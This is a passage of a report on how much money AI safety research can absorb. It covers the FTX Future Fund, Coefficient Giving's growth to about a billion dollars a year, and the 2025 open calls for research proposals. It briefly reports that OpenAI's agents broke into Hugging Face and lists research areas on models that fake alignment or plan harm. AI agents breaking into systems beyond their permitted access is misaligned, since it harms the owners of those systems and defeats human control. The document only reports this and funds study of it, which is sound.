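The Fund had hoped to attract experienced company founders from outside the field, but got few. Most of the interesting applications came from people who already worked in its areas or belonged to the effective altruism movement. It did find unfamiliar projects in biosecurity, such as work on better protective equipment. In AI, it gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, for him, students and collaborators to study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals.

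The Future Fund's call for ambitious projects drew requests for tens and even hundreds of millions of dollars. The Fund had instead wanted projects that start no larger than they need to be and can grow a great deal once they show results. Applicants can easily inflate a proposal's size, so large requests are poor evidence that a field can absorb large sums.

One commenter objected that three weeks was too short for people with full-time jobs and no ties to the movement to come up with a fundable project. Another followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but heard of the Fund only in mid-April. Their objection is fair, because the call showed only that outsiders would not respond to a brief advertisement. A longer campaign or active recruitment might have worked better, and the Fund planned to try recruiting founders later that year.

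### Regranting

The FTX Future Fund's regranting program gave selected people budgets to award on its behalf. The Fund reasoned in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) that large funders often do not know about the best opportunities, while people spread across different fields and social networks might. The program began with 21 regrantors and expanded to more than 100 in early April. Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with most near the lower end. The Fund set aside more than $100 million for a six-month trial and paid regrantors according to the amount and quality of their grantmaking.

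A regrantor found a project, dealt with the applicant and sent a recommendation to the Fund. Staff then checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on other people in the field, and usually answered within 72 hours. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by Braden Leach, a law student in Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on the subject full-time. The Fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over an offer from a law firm.

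The Fund was more enthusiastic about regranting than about either of the other channels. It would not otherwise have known about most of the grants, and they looked about as good to it as its other grants. It would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of them, by value, without deferring to the regrantor's judgement. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. It mattered more for AI than the other channels did, producing 60 of the 76 AI grants and about half the money.

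Those results do not show that regranting could absorb very large sums. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. The 11 largest grants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million, and the largest was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. The 110 smallest totaled $2 million. Small grants can bring in new people cheaply, but a funder with a billion dollars would have to make tens of thousands of them or find another way to fund larger projects.

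The saving in staff time may also be smaller than it looks. One reader asked whether the Fund's comparison counted regrantors' hours. If it did not, part of the apparent saving came from moving work from the Fund's staff to a hundred part-time grantmakers. That can still be worthwhile, because experienced staff were scarcer.

Regranting favours people whom regrantors already know. The Fund let regrantors support acquaintances if they disclosed conflicts of interest, and it kept the list of regrantors private. Defenders of the secrecy argued that publishing the names would bring regrantors too many requests and encourage applicants to flatter them or tailor proposals to their tastes. One of them admitted that privacy risked favouritism and weak accountability, and noted that the open call had offset these risks by giving outsiders another way to apply. By June the Fund had no plans to repeat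 the open call in the next few months.

The Fund assessed its grants early, based on how promising they looked when it approved them. It described its evidence on new projects and new people as promising but too recent to be conclusive. It planned to review grant quality systematically after the trial ended in October, but the whole team resigned the following month.

### Was the assessment too fast?

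By May 2022 some people in the effective altruism movement thought the Fund was handing out money with hardly any checks. Beckstead responded in the Fund's *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*. A typical grant, he wrote, began with a recommendation from a staff member or regrantor. Another staff member looked for warning signs and, where necessary, raised legal, reputational or other risks with colleagues. Technical experts reviewed the grant if needed, a further staff member endorsed it, and someone else gave final approval. The small team could manage this because it had more than a dozen outside advisers as well as the regrantors.

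One critic replied that a complex review was almost impossible in two weeks, the time the Fund had advertised for most decisions. When it missed that deadline, some applicants had to change their plans. Beckstead answered that the Fund had promised only to aim for 14 days on most proposals and had warned that large or complex ones would take longer. By then about 99 per cent of applicants had a decision.

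The longest argument was about feedback, because the Fund rejected more than 1,600 applications and gave almost none of the applicants a reason. Critics said an established organisation turned down by the field's richest new funder would struggle to explain the rejection to its staff and other donors, and that the silence would discourage promising people. Beckstead thought writing useful comments for everyone would substantially reduce what else the team could do that year. He also worried that rejected strangers might publicise a badly worded comment or threaten to sue.

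A former employee of the recruitment company TripleByte suggested a compromise. Interviewers there had ticked boxes that inserted prepared paragraphs into an email, which added about 30 seconds per candidate, and the feared lawsuits and public disputes had not happened. This seems enough to answer the claim that feedback on such a scale must be very burdensome. Beckstead found the model interesting and left open using something like it in a later round.

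Beckstead told another reader that the Fund estimated cost-effectiveness for a minority of decisions, usually when staff disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area at all. More often, staff considered whether the applicant was working on a key problem, how concrete the plans were, and how quickly the budget could reasonably grow. When he invited reports of mistaken grants, he mainly wanted to hear about problems that people could notice without an elaborate calculation.

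This is the most serious weakness in the Fund's defence, because most of the safeguards on Beckstead's list would catch a harmful grant but might well let a mediocre one through. A field can absorb any amount of harmless spending, so a funder also needs to know whether a grant does more good than the next best use of the money. That takes an estimate of the grant's value and, later, evidence of what it achieved. In its June update, the Fund promised a standard process for estimating cost-effectiveness. Until that existed, nobody could tell from the $132 million how much AI safety or any other field could absorb above a given bar for cost-effectiveness.

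Few of the critics wanted the Fund to spend less. One critic compared the Fund with Fast Grants, a programme that had inspired its quick decisions. He argued that Fast Grants could be informal because it operated alongside the NIH, which spent more than $40 billion a year, whereas the FTX Foundation was becoming the largest funder in its field. He thought the Fund should have kept its pace and invested much more in communication, expert checks and retrospective evaluation.

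### The collapse and the stranded grantees

FTX failed in November 2022 amid allegations of fraud. The Fund's team resigned on November 10 and expressed regret in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022). Some grantees had received nothing, and others only part of what they expected. The loss could also affect people who had never dealt with the Fund, since some grantees had planned to pass money on to others.

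Grantees who had been paid risked having to return the money. The people managing a bankrupt company's remaining assets can sometimes recover earlier payments to repay its creditors, which lawyers call a clawback. A small charity might have to return money it had already spent on salaries. Some grantees also felt they ought to return the money whatever the law required, because it might have belonged to FTX's customers.

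Nonlinear, a small organisation in the same movement, quickly offered bridging grants of under $10,000, funded by its staff and other individual donors. It later closed applications and sent people to larger funders. The main rescue came from Open Philanthropy. Its *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited requests from people working on AI risk or biosecurity, or building the movement around them, including those who wanted to set FTX money aside for its creditors.

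Open Philanthropy planned to judge applications to replace lost grants much as it judged others, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and expected to reject possibly a sizeable fraction of them. It also decided not to insure grantees against clawbacks. One commenter explained that such insurance could backfire, because a creditor who would not bother to sue a charity with no money would have more reason to sue if a rich foundation had agreed to cover the clawback.

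In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, Open Philanthropy announced a temporary pause on most new grants aimed at the long-term future, though it would honour existing commitments and still consider urgent requests. It had lifted the pause by the end of January 2023. It also expected to raise its funding bar, because less money was available for the same projects. A higher bar excludes projects that would have met the old one, so losing a donor reduced how much money the field could absorb, even before any researcher left.

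### What speed contributed to the damage

A slow and careful fund with the same donor would have failed on the same day. The collapse is therefore strong evidence that relying on one fortune is dangerous, but only weak evidence about the quality of quick grants. Beckstead described checks only on grantees, not on the source of the money.

Before the collapse, most worries about dependence took other forms. The post *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* observed that so much financial power in one organisation would give its small team an outsized effect on the movement. In May, a commenter asked Beckstead whether putting "FTX" in the Fund's name was a mistake, since a scandal at the company could harm everyone associated with it, but got no reply.

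The Future Fund's speed increased the number of people exposed to its collapse. In four months it had encouraged students, researchers and founders to begin new projects and made more than 30 grants for training or career changes. People who had just left a job had more to lose than an established charity with savings. If the Fund had paid the same grants in full at the start, fewer people would have been left waiting for money, but more would have faced possible clawbacks. The Future of Life Institute was safer because its donor had handed over the coins and remained solvent.

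Relying on several donors would have helped more, but in 2022 AI safety had few other donors comparable in size to the Future Fund. The organisation that rescued many of the grantees also depended mainly on one couple's fortune.

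## Coefficient Giving: from tens of millions to a billion dollars a year

Open Philanthropy, which helped many of the Future Fund's stranded grantees, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It recommends almost all the grants of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to Forbes India, Good Ventures then held about $10 billion and Moskovitz had another $11 billion. The couple want to give away the vast majority of this as quickly as they can, but their fortune keeps growing. Coefficient's spending on AI safety therefore depends less on how much money is available than on how fast its staff can find uses they consider good enough.

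### Early bets

According to *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Coefficient Giving began its AI programme in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when few philanthropists were interested in the subject. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some of its small early grants funded projects that grew much larger. In 2019, for example, it gave $250,000 to a summer programme started by Stanford students, which became the training organisation MATS.

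A much larger early grant shows how hard such grants are to judge. In 2017 the couple's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit, when OpenAI presented itself as devoted to safety. In 2026 Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, was analysing the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India valued that stake at about $500 million in November 2025, little more than 2 per cent of the couple's combined wealth. By then they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large profit would go to charity. The stake's small share of their wealth is some evidence against Chen's suspicion that Moskovitz is heavily exposed to AI, though his other investments could still lose value if the labs do.

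### The yearly figures

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving published totals for its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building. The table also includes the technical safety figures from Coefficient's March 2026 annual letter, and figures for biosecurity, which it counts separately.

| Committed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
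| Technical safety alone | $46m | $157m | – |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m by September |

If the first row includes the second, as its label implies, technical safety accounted for $111 million of the $183 million increase in 2025. The rest of the portfolio grew by about 60 per cent, from $122 million to $194 million. Growth in 2026 was uneven. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

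A figure of about $64 million for 2024 also circulates. Outsiders usually get such totals by adding up the AI grants in Coefficient's public database, which misses a lot. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) warns that the database generally leaves out grants that Coefficient advises for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied only about 15 per cent of its funds in 2024, across all causes, so they probably explain little of the gap. Classification probably explains more, because in 2024 Coefficient ran field-building as a separate programme covering all global catastrophic risks. Anyone who counted only the grants labelled as AI would have left out much of the spending on courses, mentoring and career changes.

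Narrower definitions give still lower figures. Berger reported "roughly $50 million" for technical safety research in 2024, which Coefficient later gave as $46 million. One outside count of the public database found only $28 million of technical grants. Each figure may be accurate for what it measures, but mixing them distorts the trend. Comparing $64 million for 2024 with $351 million for 2025 would imply that funding rose more than fivefold, when it doubled on Coefficient's consistent figures.

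### "Too slow"

Berger wrote in March 2025 that Coefficient had expanded its technical safety funding too slowly and was now trying to catch up. He attributed the delay to difficulty hiring qualified senior people and to disappointing results from earlier technical grants. Ajeya Cotra, who ran this part of the programme, moved to other work in 2024. Coefficient searched unsuccessfully for an experienced outsider to replace her, and Peter Favaloro took over late in the year. Coefficient had recognised early that information security, which includes protecting a model's internal parameters from theft, was important, but no one in the organisation was clearly responsible for it in those years.

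Only one of Berger's reasons concerns a shortage of grantmakers. The disappointing results concern the quality of the projects, and they suggest that more staff in 2023 might have made more grants without doing much more good. In Berger's account, AI then changed in ways that let researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real models, try out countermeasures and improve them. He admits that Coefficient noticed this late. The supply of available grants had grown, but the organisation was still using an old estimate.

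In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving was relieved that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting technical work before Coefficient scaled up. The low spending in 2024 is therefore poor evidence of how much the field could have absorbed that year. By early 2025 Coefficient had concluded that shortages of funding and talent, rather than of useful research directions, were holding technical safety back, and it issued a large public call for proposals.

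### What made the growth possible

In March 2026, Coefficient warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time starting organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. By May it was telling job applicants to expect around $1 billion, and by September it was on course to pass that figure. The number of capable researchers cannot have changed much in those six months, so most of the acceleration must have come from decisions inside Coefficient.

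The simplest change was that grants got larger. Most of Coefficient's grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks, which include AI and biosecurity, date from 2026. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue intended goals. That grant was larger than the $157 million Coefficient spent on more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025. Together with more than $70 million for Redwood and $68 million for Epoch AI, it accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the expected billion.

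A large grant saves the funder time because the recipient does much of the choosing. Irving must find researchers whom no grantmaker has assessed individually, just as Longview had to choose projects for its Future Fund money. Whether the field can absorb the $160 million depends on how well his organisation hires, which nobody could have known when Coefficient approved the grant.

Longer grants also raise the annual total of commitments. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a grant of $28.7 million over three years, made in September 2025 to a research nonprofit that was adding technical staff and a governance team. Like Epoch's grant, it counts in full in the year of approval. If Coefficient's 2025 commitments ran for an average of 18 months and its 2026 commitments for 30 months, the $351 million would pay for $234 million of work a year and the $1 billion for $400 million. Funded work would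 then grow by about 70 per cent, while commitments nearly tripled. The real averages could differ a lot from these, but any lengthening of grants makes commitments grow faster than the work they fund.

Coefficient also shortened its investigations and removed steps from its approval process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, to approve $10 million for the institute he founded to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient's process involves fewer people than the Future Fund's, in which a typical grant went through at least four. But Coefficient's grantmakers specialise and have a decade of past grants to learn from, whereas the Future Fund had four generalists and no track record.

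The programme has also broadened. Claire Zabel leads a team that plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, and Epoch AI is using its new grant partly to study the economics of AI. Biosecurity grew quickly too, but Coefficient reports it separately, so the billion-dollar figure doesn't include it.

Staff growth explains less of the increase in giving. Across all causes, Coefficient grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024 and aimed to hire about 70 more in 2026. Its AI commitments rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, far faster than the team could plausibly have grown, so each grantmaker must have been committing much more money.

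### Did Coefficient lower its bar?

Coefficient compares its global health grants with giving money to someone in the United States who earns $50,000 a year. Forbes India reported in 2025 that each dollar Coefficient granted had to do as much good as $2,000 given to such a person. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that the organisation lowered this threshold to $1,000 in 2026, so it would now fund a health programme half as cost-effective as the weakest one it would previously have accepted.

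Coefficient has not published a comparable number for AI. It tries to make the last dollar do about as much good in each of its funds, and moves money between them when one offers better returns. If it applied that rule strictly, halving the health threshold would have halved the AI threshold too. In practice it compares returns within each cause and only sometimes between them, so the change in global health suggests but doesn't prove that the AI threshold fell. In its September statement, Coefficient said it expected to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets.

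A change in Coefficient's beliefs could increase its giving just as a lower bar would. Its leaders now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. A project that could produce results by 2028 looks more valuable to someone with that view than to someone who expects transformative AI in 2045. An outsider who sees only the rise from $351 million to $1 billion cannot tell how much of it reflects better projects, greater urgency or a willingness to accept weaker grants.

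### The claim that grantmakers are the bottleneck

Coefficient said in September that staff time was the main limit on its impact. People who have worked on its grants say the whole field has too few grantmakers. A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including leaders and people in related roles. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it.

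Staffing figures in a summer 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin are in the same range. They add up to 109 people at 11 funders, including 70 at Coefficient, though many presumably do work other than investigating grants. The projected amounts for 2026 in that edition total about $1.8 billion. If 30 to 60 people directed that sum, each would be responsible for roughly $30 million to $60 million.

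The former grantmaker reported that Coefficient regularly rejected or delayed proposals that looked good enough to fund, because nobody had time to assess them. Promising ideas for new organisations went unexplored for the same reason. Coefficient later closed its call for proposals on AI governance so that staff could concentrate on creating projects themselves. One of its team leaders wrote that when it hired one fewer grantmaker, the millions of dollars that person would have granted usually went unspent for another year. He expected a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

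Both men had reasons to make the shortage sound severe. The team leader was advertising jobs, and the former grantmaker was urging readers to consider the profession while moving to another funder. Some of their evidence is harder to dismiss because it describes setbacks for Coefficient. It shut a public call, which an organisation with plenty of assessors would be unlikely to do. It also extended its application deadline in May because too few people had applied, and it often finished hiring rounds with fewer recruits than planned.

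A writer who has served as a temporary recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund challenged the claim. He named five organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The fund's recommenders study applicants for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars using common-sense judgements. He argued that Coefficient could use the same method if it works, and that the fund should stop making grants if it doesn't.

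The team leader declined to discuss particular organisations but gave four reasons why a good one might still need money. It might be seeking donors other than Coefficient. It might have uses for the money that do some good but fall below Coefficient's bar. It might have become able to spend more only recently, after Coefficient assessed it. Or it might be waiting for Coefficient to investigate an expansion.

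Only the last two involve a shortage of grantmakers. More staff would not help an organisation that wanted a different donor, and should not change the decision on a project below the funding bar. The exchange therefore supports a narrower claim than the job advertisement makes. Some good grants do wait for a grantmaker to assess them, but not every unfunded organisation is evidence of a shortage of grantmakers.

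The size of the shortage also depends on whom Coefficient is willing to hire. The former grantmaker had once said that candidates needed to be relatively senior, with perhaps six years of experience. The team leader disagreed, naming four colleagues who had joined during or soon after university and were quickly directing large sums. He said a lack of experienced managers limited how many more people like them Coefficient could hire. Another reader pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. Training more beginners or recruiting more widely might ease the shortage, but experienced grantmakers would have to spend some of their time supervising the new hires.

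### Why recruiting founders takes longer

A grantmaker who responds to an application starts with a team, a plan and a budget. Besides accepting or rejecting the proposal, the grantmaker can suggest a larger budget, drop a weak part of the plan or make later payments depend on results. When Coefficient wants an organisation that does not exist, it has to decide what is missing, write an outline, find someone able to lead the work, persuade that person to leave a job and help them hire. The team leader wanted, among other things, a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialist auditors.

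In the March letter, Coefficient wrote that helping to create new grantees took far more work per dollar at the beginning but could lead to more capacity and impact later. It added that many of its best grants had been "deeply inframarginal", meaning that they did much more good per dollar than the weakest grant it was willing to make. Such organisations belong near the top of the curve of available grants, but a funder who only waited for applications would never see them.

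Suppose a grantmaker has 400 hours. She can assess ten one-off grants of $2 million each, or look for a founder for a new organisation that would take $2 million in its first year, $10 million in its second and $20 million in its third. The ten grants would move $20 million in the first year, while a successful search would move $2 million that year and $32 million over three years. But if only one search in three produces a working organisation, the average search moves less than $11 million in three years. The search is then the better use of her time only if each dollar it moves does nearly twice as much good.

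Berger's remark about the best grants is not enough to tell whether searching for founders works, because failed searches leave no grants to remember. The history of philanthropy includes successes, such as the donor Ed Scott's help in starting the Center for Global Development. Judging the method would require knowing how many founders Coefficient approached, how many started organisations and how many of those organisations did well.

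Coefficient Giving is still investing heavily in this approach. In the summer of 2026 it advertised for recruiters, including headhunters, and in September it launched Project Tailwind, a programme for people who want to start ambitious safety organisations.

### Grantmakers and the supply of researchers

Hiring another grantmaker does not by itself add a researcher and can even take one away, since the former grantmaker aimed his appeal particularly at people with technical safety skills who were considering research. Coefficient has noticed that it competes with AI companies for staff, because some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work there. It has considered raising its own pay and expects to help other safety organisations raise theirs, which would also increase the cost of hiring researchers.

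If grantmakers have time to set up 40 organisations in a year but only 25 capable founders are willing, hiring more grantmakers to process proposals won't help. If 60 are willing, each additional grantmaker could be very valuable. In the September statement in which it blamed staff time, Coefficient also wrote that AI safety and biosecurity had more promising projects than people to work on them. This suggests that if grantmakers had more time, a shortage of people would soon become the limit, and in some specialities it may already be.

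The two limits affect each other, which is the best argument for hiring grantmakers. A good grantmaker can persuade a lab employee to start an organisation, or pay for training that produces researchers later. If that employee already works on safety, though, the lab loses a safety researcher, so the move helps safety overall only if they achieve more outside. The gain is clearer if they had been building more capable models.

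Funders other than Coefficient are also hiring. EA Funds gave the new Transformative AI Fund a full-time team. Its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution was more than four times that total. Small grants need many assessors per million dollars, so the shortage of grantmakers probably restricts beginners and new teams much more than established organisations.

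### What a billion dollars in commitments proves

The 2026 total disproves the strongest version of the view that AI safety has run out of projects. Within two years of committing $168 million in a single year, experienced grantmakers, whose job includes rejecting proposals, found over $1 billion of grants that met their standard. Some recipients had existed for years and had done work that Coefficient could inspect.

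It does not show that organisations have spent the money or that they can. Evidence that the field had absorbed the billion dollars would have to come from the number and quality of researchers grantees hire, how much money they leave unspent and what their work changes. In September 2026, most of the large grants were too recent to provide that evidence. Berger had expressed a similar reservation about the previous expansion, writing in 2025 that its results remained to be seen.

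The total is also little evidence of whether the field could absorb a second billion. Coefficient gave large grants first to groups it already trusted. Redwood and Epoch cannot triple their budgets every year, so further growth depends increasingly on organisations that are new or do not yet exist. Coefficient describes the dollar figures as a proxy for how many opportunities it is finding and says it would choose impact over moving more money. That may well be true, but the people who approve the grants also judge whether they meet the bar, and no outsider has published a comparable assessment of the whole portfolio.

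### What follows from depending on one donor

Coefficient's large share of the field's money affects which projects people propose as well as which ones get funded. A founder who needs tens of millions of dollars has a reason to design something Coefficient will like. When Coefficient also chooses which gap to fill and recruits the founder, its view of the problem influences the organisation from the start. Berger acknowledged this danger in the March letter, warning against a funder who thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees "almost like subcontractors". Funding any proposal that passes a fixed bar leaves more room for ideas the funder would not have had, but Coefficient is moving away from that model in AI.

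Good Ventures also declines to fund some work that Coefficient's staff would support. Coefficient's example is conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. It sends such opportunities to other donors, which is partly why it says it can offer them better grants than Good Ventures' own marginal ones, a claim examined later. A policy group may need other donors even if Good Ventures is willing to fund it, because politicians judge advocates partly by who funds them. An organisation working on European policy, for example, benefits from European funding.

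Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want no single donor to supply more than a minority of their funding. This can limit how much they take from Coefficient, even if they could usefully spend more. Under a limit of one half, an organisation that raises $2 million elsewhere can accept only $2 million from Coefficient. Each additional dollar from other donors lets it accept one more from Coefficient, so if it needs $10 million in total, it must raise another $3 million from other donors.

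In 2025 Coefficient gave about $400 million by Manifund's count, while all the other listed funders together gave less than $160 million. If every grantee had limited Coefficient to half of its funding and relied only on these funders, Coefficient could have given no more than the others did. Many grantees must therefore have relied on Coefficient more than the leading ones say they want to, or found money from donors and customers outside the list.

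Coefficient is trying to bring in other donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz had always intended its research to serve other people's giving as well as their own. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors across all its causes, with much of it going to subjects such as lead poisoning and economic growth. Those donors make Coefficient less dependent on one fortune, but they rely on the same staff to choose the grants, so a project that those staff have misjudged still needs a donor who takes advice from someone else.

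## Open calls for technical research: Coefficient Giving's 2025 call and the Alignment Project

In a request for proposals, a funder publicly names topics and invites anyone to apply. Such calls reach researchers whom the funder's staff have never met, and they produce a set of proposed projects with budgets that can be counted, so they are the most direct measure available of how many research projects a field has ready to fund. Two large calls for technical AI safety research opened in 2025, one run by Coefficient Giving, then still named Open Philanthropy, and the other by a coalition led by Britain's AI Security Institute.

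### Coefficient's $40 million experiment

In February 2025 Coefficient Giving said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical research over the next five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Its *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research lists 21 research areas, including finding inputs that make a model misbehave, monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of harmful plans, and testing whether a model only pretends to share its trainers' goals. Coefficient marked eight areas as favourites and warned that it would be hard to persuade it to fund work in three others, including entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than humans. It admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its own assessors knew.

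Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which Coefficient aimed to answer within two weeks. It then asked promising applicants for research plans, a timeline and a budget. Staff expected to decide on small grants after a short video call and to discuss larger ones at more length. In an earlier version of the call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, they hoped to decide within about two months of the application, but they later counted the two months from the full proposal. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million and could pay for anything from access to commercial models to a new research institute, though new institutes had to meet a higher standard.

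Coefficient Giving described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding, but it does not seem to have published the result. In its annual letter, it says the call helped to more than triple its technical safety giving, to $157 million in 2025. Outsiders cannot work out an acceptance rate or an average award without the number of applications, the number of awards and the call's own total. Under the advertised terms, $40 million could pay for anything from eight grants of $5 million to 800 grants of $50,000.

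Coefficient made more than 200 technical grants in 2025, averaging less than $785,000 each. Large grants to two established organisations, Redwood Research ($36 million) and FAR.AI ($28.7 million), raise that average considerably. If both count in full towards the $157 million total, the others averaged less than $470,000. Together, the two grants also exceed the $40 million planned for the call, so much of that year's growth probably came from outside it.

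According to Coefficient Giving's late-2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, some of the call's money went to academic and independent researchers for single projects. The technical team had only three grantmakers at the time. If it had three all year, each handled almost 70 successful grants, or more than one a week, as well as reading unsuccessful proposals. The team wrote that with more staff it might reopen the call and perhaps keep it open permanently.

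Applications officially closed on April 15, 2025. The form stayed open until July 15, mainly for people whom Coefficient had asked to revise their ideas, but by then most of the staff were busy with later stages of the process. By August 2026, MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* listed drafting a section of a future call among the tasks for trainees, so Coefficient was at least considering another one.

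Coefficient Giving's separate call on AI governance came closer to a direct test of absorptive capacity. Its *Request for Proposals* set no minimum or maximum number of awards. Staff intended to fund, or recommend to other donors, every application above their bar, and hoped to keep the form open indefinitely. A call run that way would eventually show how much money applicants' good proposals could absorb. Coefficient closed the call in January 2026 so that staff could create projects themselves, but said it was excited about the applications it had funded. The closure therefore suggests that applicants were not proposing some of the things Coefficient most wanted, rather than that good proposals had run out.

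### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with just over £15 million. The project funds research into making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. At launch, according to DIGIT, it offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and, for companies, venture capital from private investors. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic supplied the computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

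By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million.

| Type of partner | At launch | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Canadian AI Safety Institute | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
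| Charities and other nonprofits | Schmidt Sciences, CIFAR, Halcyon Futures | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy |
| Investors | Safe AI Fund | Sympatico Ventures |

OpenAI's £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, is the only one of these contributions with a widely reported value. The other £21.4 million mixes taxpayers' money with gifts from companies, charities and investors, so the whole fund can't be counted as public spending or as philanthropy. Adding the Alignment Project to Manifund's list of AI safety funders may also count the contributions of Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund twice, because both are already on the list.

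The project is also not fully independent of the frontier labs, because OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy administers that money, though, and OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects win (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*).

The Alignment Project's first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute judged every application on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The 60 winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's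 international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The project therefore accepted at most 7.5 per cent of its applicants, but 59 per cent of those it shortlisted. If the 60 winners received the whole £27 million, the average award was £450,000, or about $600,000. The true average may be lower. The AI Security Institute describes the £27 million as "awarded" on the project's website, but both it and the government called the money available in their announcements. If the total includes the £5 million in computing credits, the average cash award falls to about £367,000. It would be lower still if the institute kept some money for the next round, which it promised in February 2026 to open that summer.

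### Drawing in outsiders

The UK government's official listing, *The Alignment Project*, also invites applications from researchers who are "just beginning to explore" the subject. Winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, although an award of £450,000 is far below the $4 million that Myers estimated it would take to shift a biomedical scientist's work by 30 per cent.

Two of the three projects the institute describes in detail suggest an explanation. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's choices, and they will apply their methods to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will take a training method that Silverstein developed with a colleague, test it at a larger scale, and see whether it makes the behaviour of trained models easier to predict and steer. All four can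 stay close to their existing expertise because the call matched them with AI safety questions that suited their methods, which costs much less than retraining them.

It also means that some of this research might have happened without the grant, though not with the same application to safety. The third project comes from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio was on the Alignment Project's advisory board at its launch, so the organizers did not need the call to find him.

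Coefficient's call would probably have attracted fewer of these people. The economists' project, for example, does not clearly fit any of the call's 21 areas. Max Nadeau, who answered applicants' questions about the call, said that applications commonly failed because applicants had not read the eligibility criteria, had not shown how their idea differed from earlier research, or had not shown that their team had ever carried out a machine-learning project. He suggested that beginners find an experienced collaborator. The two calls drew rather different groups of researchers, so neither pool of applicants shows the whole supply of people who could do technical AI safety research.

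### Why 7.5 per cent is hard to interpret

An acceptance rate doesn't show how much more money a field could use well. Suppose two fields each receive 800 applications and each have enough money to fund 60, but only 60 projects meet the funding bar in the first field, while 300 do in the second. Both funders accept 7.5 per cent, yet doubling the budget would add no worthwhile projects in the first field and 60 in the second. A donor also needs to know how many rejected projects met the bar and how much they would have cost. Neither AI safety call provides a figure comparable to the National Science Foundation's $2 billion of highly rated but unfunded proposals.

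Acceptance rates also vary widely with the kind of call, from the Future Fund's 4 per cent to the Long-Term Future Fund's 37 per cent. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a small-grants programme that covers many subjects. It funded 42 of the 654 applications it received in 2025, or 6.4 per cent, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). This is almost the same rate as the Alignment Project's, which suggests that low rates mostly reflect how easy it is to apply and how many people hear about the call.

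The same post gives three reasons why some good ideas went unfunded: the organisers sometimes lacked the time to study an idea closely enough to trust it, some cases involved complicated conflicts of interest, and sometimes the money ran out. More funding would have directly helped only the last group. A large AI safety call presumably rejects projects for similar reasons, and its acceptance rate reflects all of them.

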